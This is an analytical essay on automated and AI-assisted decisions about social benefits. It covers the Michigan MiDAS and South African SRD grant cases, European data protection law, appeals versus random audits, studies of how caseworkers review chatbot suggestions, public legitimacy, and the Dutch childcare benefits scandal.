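Grant Bauserman did see his notices. In December 2014 the agency claimed that he owed $19,910, and he protested online within the deadline. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's independent hearing office, which sent the matter back to the agency. Six months later, with the protest unresolved, the agency intercepted his tax refund. He filed a class action on 9 September 2015. Three weeks after that, the agency reviewed the information he had submitted and declared its findings "null and void". The hearing office had not heard his case in that time, and his protest had not suspended collection.

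When claimants challenged the fraud accusations, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for them (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In effect, claimants had been left to prove they had not committed fraud.

The agency eventually reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That comes to about 53,000 false accusations. Carr and others give the error rate as 93%, but that figure covers only findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

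Bauserman's lawsuit took more than eight years. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages under it. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

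Most of the people MiDAS accused got nothing from that settlement. The court had ruled that claimants had six months from the first seizure to bring a case, so the settlement covers only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Lawyers had a list of about 8,100 people who might qualify, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Someone whose refund the agency seized in January 2015 had the same grievance as Bauserman and could recover the refund, but got no share of the compensation.

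### South Africa's online grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with no means of supporting themselves. It pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to roughly 8 million people. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks applicants against government records, such as those on tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (May, 2026) reports that SASSA and the social development department have also contracted commercial banks to check applicants' bank accounts every month. Anyone who has received more than 624 rand in the month fails this check.

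Both checks make predictable mistakes. The government's databases are often out of date, so they can list a person as a student or an employee long after she has stopped being one. The bank check adds up deposits regardless of what they were for. If a man with no income receives 700 rand from his brother to buy medicine for their mother, the system counts the money as income and refuses him the grant.

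He could appeal online, but rules in force since August 2021 barred him from submitting anything new. The appeal tribunal would have to rely on the information that had produced the mistake, without his brother's letter or the pharmacy receipt. The Citizen reports that the tribunal consists of independent professionals from outside the agency and the department, but their independence is little use to him if they can't consider that evidence.

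According to the George Herald (2024), the department said it had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals. Its director of appeals presented the low rate as a sign of good checking. That may be right, but an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will almost always produce the same answer, right or wrong. Its success rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether the original decisions were accurate.

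The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court over the regulations. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled for them on most points. Twala struck down the online-only rule and both automated checks. SASSA had called one of these, the bank check, a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala also defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under the regulation on appeals, applicants "may not" rely on new evidence, and Twala deleted the word "not". The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Twala doubted that widening it would be enough, because people would still wait too long between applying for the grant and having an appeal.

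The number of people the checks wrongly exclude is uncertain. In the High Court, the challengers cited a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible applicants. Researchers had inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people move in and out of work, without rechecking individual cases. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers put the database error rate at 33% at the later appeal hearing.

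The number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital application process. But the regulations that set out this process also cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350, which probably explains some of the fall.

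Other people never received a decision they could appeal, so even a perfect appeal process would not help them. In a survey by the Institute for Economic Justice (2026), a quarter of the respondents who had never received the grant in its current form had not applied, and about 70% of those were eligible in a typical month. Some had no device to apply on. Nearly 12% thought they qualified but expected a refusal. The institute is a party to the case, so its figures deserve some caution.

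The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, counsel for the department and SASSA, argued that about 15 million people were on the system and that using humans instead would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He accepted that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have it corrected. That defence depends on an appeal that the government had conceded was inadequate.

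The worry about numbers is reasonable, though, because appeals are already in the millions and SASSA could hardly ask an official to read an explanation of every deposit. It could reduce the need for explanations by changing the rule so that a single gift no longer counts as income. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November.

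### What European and British law guarantees

European law makes some of these steps rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. European data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, so it protects people who have never objected (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to.

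Under the contract and consent exceptions, the GDPR itself gives the person, such as a bank's customer, the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on legislation instead. The article requires that legislation to contain suitable safeguards but doesn't list them, so a claimant's protection depends on what her national legislature wrote.

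An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan, the agency can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that its staff took the decision. The applicant then has nobody to challenge over the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

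The same reasoning should apply to a public agency that buys a fraud score from a contractor and has an official sign the result. But a claimant would have to show how heavily officials relied on the score, and the agency holds the records that could prove that reliance.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version, and since 5 February 2026 it has generally permitted significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards provide notice and a second look, but they don't require an independent forum, suspend enforcement or make anyone correct the rule for other people.

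These safeguards apply only if the decision had no meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that this excludes cases where an official was meaningfully involved but an AI recommendation still strongly influenced the outcome. "Meaningful" is also hard to define, and a claimant may not know whether an official's involvement in her case qualifies, and so which rights she has.

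Huq proposes a solution based on *Tameside*, a 1976 case about grammar schools, in which the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the legal question. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on a system should therefore find out how reliable it is. This duty is sensible, but the courts enforce it lightly, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that test is demanding enough for AI.

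Benefit law separately gives a universal credit claimant the right to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, whether or not Article 22C applies. The gap matters more where no such appeal exists, for example if a score has led officials to investigate someone.

### The errors nobody appeals

Even an appeal process that works well corrects only the decisions people appeal. Suppose a department makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If one in ten of the people wronged files an appeal, and 80% of those 500 appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 400 decisions and 4,600 remain wrong.

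The true error rate is 5%, but a minister could use the same figures to make the system sound excellent by reporting that only 400 of 100,000 decisions, or 0.4%, were overturned.

Getting more wronged people to appeal can correct more errors than improving the tribunal. If every wronged person who appealed won, the tribunal would correct 500 errors instead of 400. If twice as many appealed and the success rate stayed the same, it would correct 800. To correct even half of the errors at that success rate, more than six in ten wronged people would have to appeal. So the early steps, such as notice and help, deserve at least as much attention as the hearing.

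If an auditor picks 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions at random and investigates each one properly, she should find about 50 errors. The number will vary by chance, but in about 95% of such audits the estimated error rate would fall between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%.

| | Individual appeals | Random audit of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 400 | About 50 |
| Error rate they suggest | 0.4% | About 5% |
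| Estimate of all wrong decisions | None | Roughly 3,600 to 6,400 |

The audit finds far fewer errors than the appeals do, but it provides an estimate of how many the appeals miss, which is 4,600. It also includes people who never opened the letter or who assumed the computer was right. Appeals can't provide such an estimate because the people who appeal are unusual. They may have an adviser or more money at stake, and they are more likely to have a strong case.

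An audit can also show what went wrong. If 3,000 of the 5,000 errors come from one faulty rule, about 30 of the 50 errors the auditor finds will come from it too. The department could then correct the rule and rerun every case it affected, without waiting for complaints.

Audits also have weaknesses. An auditor who checks decisions against the databases that produced them will approve the same mistakes, so she has to collect fresh evidence, such as payslips, and talk to claimants. Small samples can also miss rare errors. If a fault harms 100 people in 100,000, a random audit of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of finding none of them. One determined appellant might expose that fault. People who never applied won't appear in a sample of decisions, which is why surveys like the South African one are useful.

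### When claimants challenge the rule together

A collective challenge can attack the faulty rule directly. The South African case is about the regulations, so a final victory could help people who took no part in it. In Robodebt, by contrast, the government kept averaging incomes for two years after Terry Carney ruled against the method in individual appeals.

Collective cases depend on individual ones for evidence. Twala relied on statements from grant applicants whom the databases had wrongly excluded, and the government had not contradicted those statements. An audit could have measured how common the problem was, but the court learned from the statements how it arose and how it affected people.

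But these cases are slow and can have awkward results. Michigan's settlement excluded people because of when the agency first took their money. In South Africa, the Treasury has insisted that the government hold back its planned replacement for the grant until the appeal court rules. Claimants also need to find one another and a lawyer willing to take the case, which is difficult when each believes the error is hers alone. The people MiDAS accused had no way of knowing that most of the other accusations were false too.

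Requiring the agency to publish regular audits would make this easier. Claimants and their lawyers could see that a pattern exists, and officials would find it harder to say they didn't know. Someone outside the agency should choose the sample, because the agency could easily pick simple cases. Individual appeals would still be necessary, because the aunt gets nothing from an audit that finds a 5% error rate unless her case is in the sample or shares a cause with one that is.

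### Appeals written with AI

If the main problem is that so few people appeal, a language model looks like a good remedy. It can explain a refusal in the claimant's language, find the deadline and draft the letter in minutes, at almost no cost. The universal credit claimants who typed their challenges into an online journal got a reply instead of a formal reconsideration. They might have done better with a draft that named the procedure they wanted.

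A model can do less about the other steps. It can't obtain a record that the agency refuses to disclose, and in South Africa even an excellent letter couldn't have introduced new evidence, because that was banned. A model can also give bad advice, as New York's MyCity chatbot did when it misled employers about tips.

Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. This could be good news if the extra work comes from wronged people who would once have given up. But it could also come from hopeless cases, or from longer documents in the same number of cases, and the total workload doesn't show which.

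The mix of appeals matters because tribunals can hear only so many cases. In the example with 5,000 errors, suppose the tribunal can decide 1,000 appeals a year. Before AI, it receives 500 from wronged people and 500 from people whose decisions were correct. It hears them all and corrects 400 errors. AI tools then raise the first group to 2,000 and the second to 5,000. If the tribunal still decides 1,000, in no particular order, only about 286 will come from wronged people, and it will correct about 229 errors that year, even though four times as many wronged people have appealed.

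These numbers are invented, and the result depends on weak appeals growing faster than strong ones. If both grew at the same rate, the tribunal would still correct 400 errors a year, but the queue would be longer. With enough staff to hear all 7,000 appeals, it would correct 1,600. AI assistance could therefore restore some of the balance if governments paid for the hearings.

An agency that receives many appeals should first sort them by the rule they dispute. If 2,000 people complain about the five-night threshold, a tribunal can settle the point in one case and the agency can apply the answer to the rest, including families who never wrote. This would be better than letting software decide appeals or restricting them with fees or shorter deadlines, as agencies may be tempted to do. Fees and deadlines would mostly deter the people with the least money and help. But the agency would have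 to want to know whether its rule is wrong, and it has little reason to hurry if it can keep enforcing its decisions during an appeal.

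## Human involvement: its effect on decisions and on public acceptance

An appeal can help only after a wrong decision has reached somebody. Many governments therefore promise an earlier check, in which an official must approve what the system proposes. They hope that the official will notice mistakes and that people will more readily accept a decision if a human took part in it. But an official's approval can reassure people without catching errors, and it may then protect the department more than the claimant.

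### What oversight rules ask of officials

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that an official must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the evidence in the case without relying on the system's output.

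Green argues that people mostly can't do what these rules require. An agency can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly, rejecting good advice and following bad advice. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. People also tend to defer to automated systems (automation bias), even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

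Part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. An agency usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When critics objected, the service described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff reviewed. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have been more careful, but he hadn't chosen the system.

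Green concludes that if an algorithm is safe only when officials keep overriding it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting any algorithm for important decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence, and the agency should need democratic approval to go ahead.

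Human review can work, however. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their family screening tool's errors. The sensible reading of Green is therefore that an agency has to show that its own review works.

### Whose errors officials correct

An official might also catch errors for some people and let them through for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave 605 participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so this experiment found no automation bias.

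A second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the same selective pattern. They ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. This explanation is plausible, but one experiment can't show how long such alertness lasts.

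If officials in a real office do override the system selectively, the agency's overall override rate won't reveal it. Suppose officials reject 10% of the system's proposed refusals, which could suggest that they are exercising independent judgment. They may be rejecting 15% for one group of claimants and 5% for another with equally strong cases. The agency would then be discriminating even if the system treated both groups alike. Studies have found a related problem among judges who use risk scores. To detect selective overrides, an agency has to compare override rates across groups.

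### Experiments with language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps but don't decide applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, without manuals or a search engine. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a suggested answer to every question from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance.

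| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped on average. But caseworkers with an almost perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, because they rejected many correct suggestions.

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points from the control group's 38% on the same questions. On the easy ones among these, accuracy fell by about two-thirds, so people were abandoning answers they would probably have got right alone. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

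The caseworkers couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where zero means no linear relationship. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed with it did not vary significantly with its quality.

These results imply that if accuracy were all that mattered, it could be better to send out a chatbot's answers unchecked than to have caseworkers review them. In the experiment, caseworkers chose the right answer about 73% of the time after a correct suggestion and about 20% of the time after a wrong one. If a chatbot got 85 of 100 questions of this difficulty right, caseworkers reviewing its answers at those rates would correct three of its 15 mistakes but change about 23 of its correct answers to wrong ones. They would end up with 65 right, which is far more than the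 38 they would get alone but fewer than the chatbot's 85.

The experiment probably understates how well reviewers can perform. The researchers chose hard questions, and these caseworkers cover many benefits, whereas officials who decide food stamp claims specialise. More than a third of the participants also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers face competing demands at work too.

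Real systems also aren't accurate enough to go without review. On Vals AI's *public benefits bench*, a set of 459 food stamp questions, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scores about 77%, which Vals AI considers well short of what a system would need to answer such questions unsupervised. The two sets of questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an agency could easily have a system that needs supervision and staff who can't provide it.

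One common idea is to let the model handle the cases it is confident about and send people the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's top answers made people considerably more accurate on the questions it got right, but gave them no meaningful gain on those it got wrong, where their help was needed. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The questions were not benefit claims, but the result suggests that an official who receives the doubtful cases should not receive the model's conclusions with them.

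A trial in a working agency had more mixed results. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for officials in Colorado who decide unemployment claims. It suggested issues to pursue and drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. Eight officials worked on past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers from the agency compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

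The reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with the tool. The officials saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. Yet all eight called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes.

The agency could have reached the opposite conclusion if it had compared the tool only with its old files. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and they preferred the original questions in 31%. But the officials in the trial also did better than the originals when they worked without the tool, perhaps because they had no backlog or knew they were being studied. The agency might therefore have credited the software with an improvement that its staff could make by themselves.

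Two of the officials said the tool often pointed them to issues they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with the tool, and the help closed the gap between them and their colleagues. If that holds for more than two people, it could make a claimant's result depend less on who handles her case. But the trial measured the quality of questions, so it doesn't show whether officials would catch a model's wrong decision.

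People's enthusiasm for a tool they use is weak evidence that it works. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that 75% of public workers who used AI were optimistic about its role in their field, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. But workers who were already optimistic may have been more likely to start using AI, a possibility noted in the survey.

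### What a reviewer needs

Review matters only if the official has enough time for it. An official who must approve 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, including opening the file. Software that speeds up preparation can make this worse if managers respond by raising the target. The same survey warns that output measures will overstate the benefits of AI if rising expectations absorb the gains, and recommends that employers also track workload.

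She also needs the right information, in the right order. If she reads only the model's summary, she can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary but not whether the summary left something out. In universal credit, for example, an official who confirms that the deduction for carer's allowance is correct could approve a carer's award without noticing that the extra amount for caring is missing.

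*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that officials record their own judgement before they see the system's, and that the system give a range instead of a single figure. Green also thinks a preliminary judgement is promising. It takes more work, since the official has to work through the case as if there were no system, but if she then agrees with the system, she has reached that view independently.

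Polished writing can make it harder for people to judge whether an AI's answer is accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify the answer. This should help caseworkers who have time to open the policy, but others may be misled if they take the quotation itself as a sign of accuracy.

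Then there is skill. Someone who couldn't decide the claim herself is unlikely to see what is wrong with a plausible refusal. Skills also fade when software does most of the work, so a department may need to keep giving its reviewers some cases to decide from scratch. The survey of public workers found that frontline staff are less familiar with the rules on generative AI than their colleagues, although they use it no less. (Where a system can do what none of its reviewers can, training alone won't be enough.)

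Finally, the official must be free to disagree with the system without being penalised for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow the computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility. An official who approves a wrong refusal can say that the system recommended it, but if she wrongly overrides the system, she alone is responsible for the mistake.

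Some agencies add to this pressure by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This stops officials from departing from the system on a whim or out of prejudice. But an official with a full queue will notice that overriding the system takes longer than accepting its recommendation with one click.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes asking officials for reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Written reasons can turn into stock phrases, so I would rely more on the audit. A department could also put test files with known errors into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. A low count wouldn't prove that reviewers are careless, since they might have only two minutes per file.

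All of this costs money, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. A department that can't afford review of this quality shouldn't offer the official's approval as a reason to trust the system.

### The duty to find out whether the system works

Even an excellent reviewer can't tell from one file whether a system is wrong once in 100 cases or once in five. Somebody has to look at many cases together. The duty to inquire, which Huq draws from *Tameside*, would require the public authority to do this whenever AI materially influences its decisions.

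In that case a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and the education minister ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and made adequate inquiries. The minister knew about the threat, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably without the teachers' cooperation.

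A fraud score can lead an official into both mistakes. She may ask whether the score is high when the law requires her to ask whether the person is entitled to the money. She may also count the score against a claimant without knowing how often such scores are right, in which case she, like the minister, has too little information.

Huq thinks that how far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. Paul Craig suggests more searching review than usual where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk, but Huq thinks the courts' existing light test is enough. Under that test, courts intervene when missing information is so central that deciding without it was irrational, and the more an authority relies on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes. Courts have also said that adequate information matters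 more when an authority has wide discretion. Huq's argument is reasonable, but an authority that gathers some poor evidence about its system might still pass such a light test.

The DWP's Advances Model flags requests for advance payments, which staff then review. A reviewer would want to know what share of flagged requests turn out to be fraudulent and, given the disparities the department found, whether that share is similar for claimants of different nationalities. She can't work this out on her own, but the department can by mixing randomly chosen requests in with the flagged ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

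If reviewers found fraud in 20% of the flagged requests and 2% of the random ones, the model would be identifying risky requests, and the department could then check whether it does so fairly. If the figures were 20% and 18%, flagged requests would be only slightly more likely to be fraudulent than random ones, and reviewers would be wrong to treat a flag as grounds for suspicion. Hiding the flags also prevents reviewers from finding more fraud in flagged requests because they expect it there.

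Huq's version of the duty makes the public authority responsible, so it avoids the outcome Green fears, in which junior staff take the blame for a system their superiors chose. It would be especially useful where an official's involvement puts a decision outside the safeguards of Article 22C. But a court can enforce the duty only if somebody brings a case, and a claimant may not know that a model played any part in the decision about her.

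### Whether a human makes a decision easier to accept

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 respondents judge EU policy decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the process and results of joint decisions no differently from those of politicians alone. On this evidence, keeping people involved restores much of the acceptance lost under full automation.

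A benefit refusal, unlike EU policy, affects one person, who may never learn what the official did. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, review a long line of research showing that people are more satisfied with an outcome, even an unfavourable one, if they think the process was fair. People care about "voice", a chance to be heard, and "benevolence", signs that the decision-maker is willing to consider their needs. An official can provide both by listening to a claimant, but the claimant sees neither when the official approves the system's proposal in a back office.

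Transparency may do less than its supporters hope. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining step by step how the algorithm worked did not make people see it as fairer. They did see it as fairer when they could try out other allocations, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation, although 80% of the groups changed nothing.

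Wielinga and Buijsman take this as support for the importance of voice. They acknowledge that people may instead have experimented with the alternatives, seen that none was better and accepted the algorithm for its results. If voice is what counts, a benefits agency should let claimants speak to someone, but if the results persuaded people, showing claimants how other outcomes would compare might work as well.

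By contrast, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue on theoretical grounds that a limited form of transparency, giving people justifications for decisions, could be enough for perceived legitimacy. Lee and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this because they explained to participants how the algorithm divided the goods, but not why that division was right.

An algorithm's reasons for a decision seem to affect whether people see it as legitimate. In another experiment that Wielinga and Buijsman discuss, by Martin and Waldman (2022), participants did not regard decisions made on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds as legitimate, whether the result was good or bad. When the grounds were acceptable, they judged favourable decisions more legitimate than unfavourable ones.

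None of these experiments compared a refusal that an official had carefully reviewed with one that an official had merely signed. That is the comparison that matters to a claimant, but she cannot make it if the two refusal letters look the same.

### Accepting power that is not rightful

Abiri offers a broader account of what makes people accept rule by AI, and argues that good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy. Social media companies, for example, gave people far more ways to speak but still faced a crisis over who gave them the right to set the rules. Abiri proposes three principles for public and private systems, which each country would adapt to its own institutions.

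Integration means making the important rules in institutions that people already recognise as representing them. For a public agency, the rules would go in a statute or formal regulations, with reasons, regular dates for revision and a way for people to petition for changes. For example, a rule that a child "normally lives" with an aunt if they spend at least five nights a week with her would appear in regulations that the public had a chance to comment on, instead of only in a computer program.

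Familiarity means that people can recognise the rules, anticipate how they will apply and navigate them. The agency would publish a rulebook in plain language, keep its terms stable and record what changed and why. Abiri favours fewer, usable documents over mass disclosure, and wants them to follow the forms of public reasoning that a country already trusts.

Contestation means a credible second look at a decision. Abiri asks for impartial review, effective remedies, short published deadlines, guaranteed access for reviewers to the information they need, and a public register of appeals and the rule changes that follow. An agency's silence should not count as a refusal. None of the three principles requires an official to approve every decision beforehand.

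One objection is that people can accept power that isn't rightful, and Abiri's own evidence supports it. Fu, Xu and Zhang found that, among Chinese respondents, the outward forms of law increased perceived legitimacy even for online censorship, and even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect, but the study still implies that a government can win acceptance for censorship by putting it in proper legal form.

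Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation displays policies and review boards that change little in practice, and thinks this loses its effect once people see it as theatre. But a claimant who reads that "an officer has reviewed your case" can't tell whether the officer spent an hour on it or 40 seconds, and the review reassures her more easily when she knows less about it. On Pettit's account, her contentment would not make her free, just as a slave's affection for a kindly master does not free the slave.

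Abiri could reply that these principles are about public recognition, which matters in itself because governments depend on voluntary cooperation. Abiri also treats resistance as a sign that authorisation, reasons or a route of challenge may be missing. That seems right, but a lack of resistance is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. The woman who was missing out on £400 a month for her nephew didn't complain because she didn't know she could claim it. People can also resist a system that is accurate, authorised and open to challenge simply because they dislike machines.

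Acceptance is better evidence of legitimacy when people know what they are accepting. Suppose a department tests its reviewers with planted errors and finds that they catch one wrong refusal in five. It could send some claimants the usual letter and others a letter that includes this figure and the average time an official spends on a case. If far fewer people in the second group accepted their refusals as fair, the department would know that claimants who got the usual letter trusted the review more than it deserved.

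## Reversibility: undoing decisions and withdrawing systems

Reviewers miss some wrong refusals, and many of the people affected never appeal, so a department will sometimes discover that its software has been making the same mistake for a year or more. By then it may have thousands of decisions to correct and too few staff to manage without the software.

### Decisions, effects and reliance

The decision itself is usually the easiest thing to undo. Suppose the aunt wins her appeal eight months after the department refused her the extra payment. The tribunal can cancel the refusal with one order, and the department can send her the arrears the same week.

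The effects on her life are harder to undo. If she couldn't afford to keep her nephew and he went to live with foster parents, paying her the arrears won't bring him back. She may also have borrowed at high interest or missed rent payments, and eight months later she may not be able to prove either.

The department's reliance on the program is a separate problem. If the department switches the program off, somebody else has to decide tomorrow's claims. This matters for legitimacy because a public that has authorised a system must be able to change its mind, as with consent. A parliament can vote to withdraw a system, but the vote gives it little control if thousands of people would then go unpaid.

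### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the final amount after the year ends. A family that did nothing wrong can therefore owe back money it has already paid to the childcare provider.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score new ones. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores but didn't learn why the model had picked them. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model only gave advice, though, and suspicion also came from a separate team that investigated childcare agencies and stopped the benefit for whole groups of their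 customers at once.

A repayment rule made the suspicion financially ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros, the benefit covered 10,000, and a mother could prove only 1,900 of her 2,000 euro share. A proportionate rule would have required her to repay about 83 euros, but the authority demanded all 10,000. It also refused affordable payment plans to parents it believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so an appeal offered little protection.

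NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that families then faced serious financial trouble, divorces, and the removal of children from their parents' custody. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

### Six years of compensation

The government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, and expected there to be several thousand. About 69,500 parents applied and some 44,000 received compensation of at least 30,000 euros each. After a full assessment, the average payment was 40,400 euros. That implies a total of about 1.8 billion euros, excluding payments for additional damage, payments to children, and administrative costs.

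Money could pay off a debt but couldn't restore a marriage or the years a child spent away from home. A child who was eight when the risk model came into use is now 21. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), the government acknowledged that it could never fully compensate this suffering. The legal claims are still growing. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about a judgment, published on 25 November, in which the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

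Officials have now assessed nearly all the applications. The remaining work is mostly compensation for additional damage, such as a lost job or home, which parents can claim in two ways. They can list their losses on a government website and expect an offer in about a month, or tell their story to the foundation SGH, which takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Perhaps people whom the state once refused to believe want somebody to listen to them, even if it takes longer.

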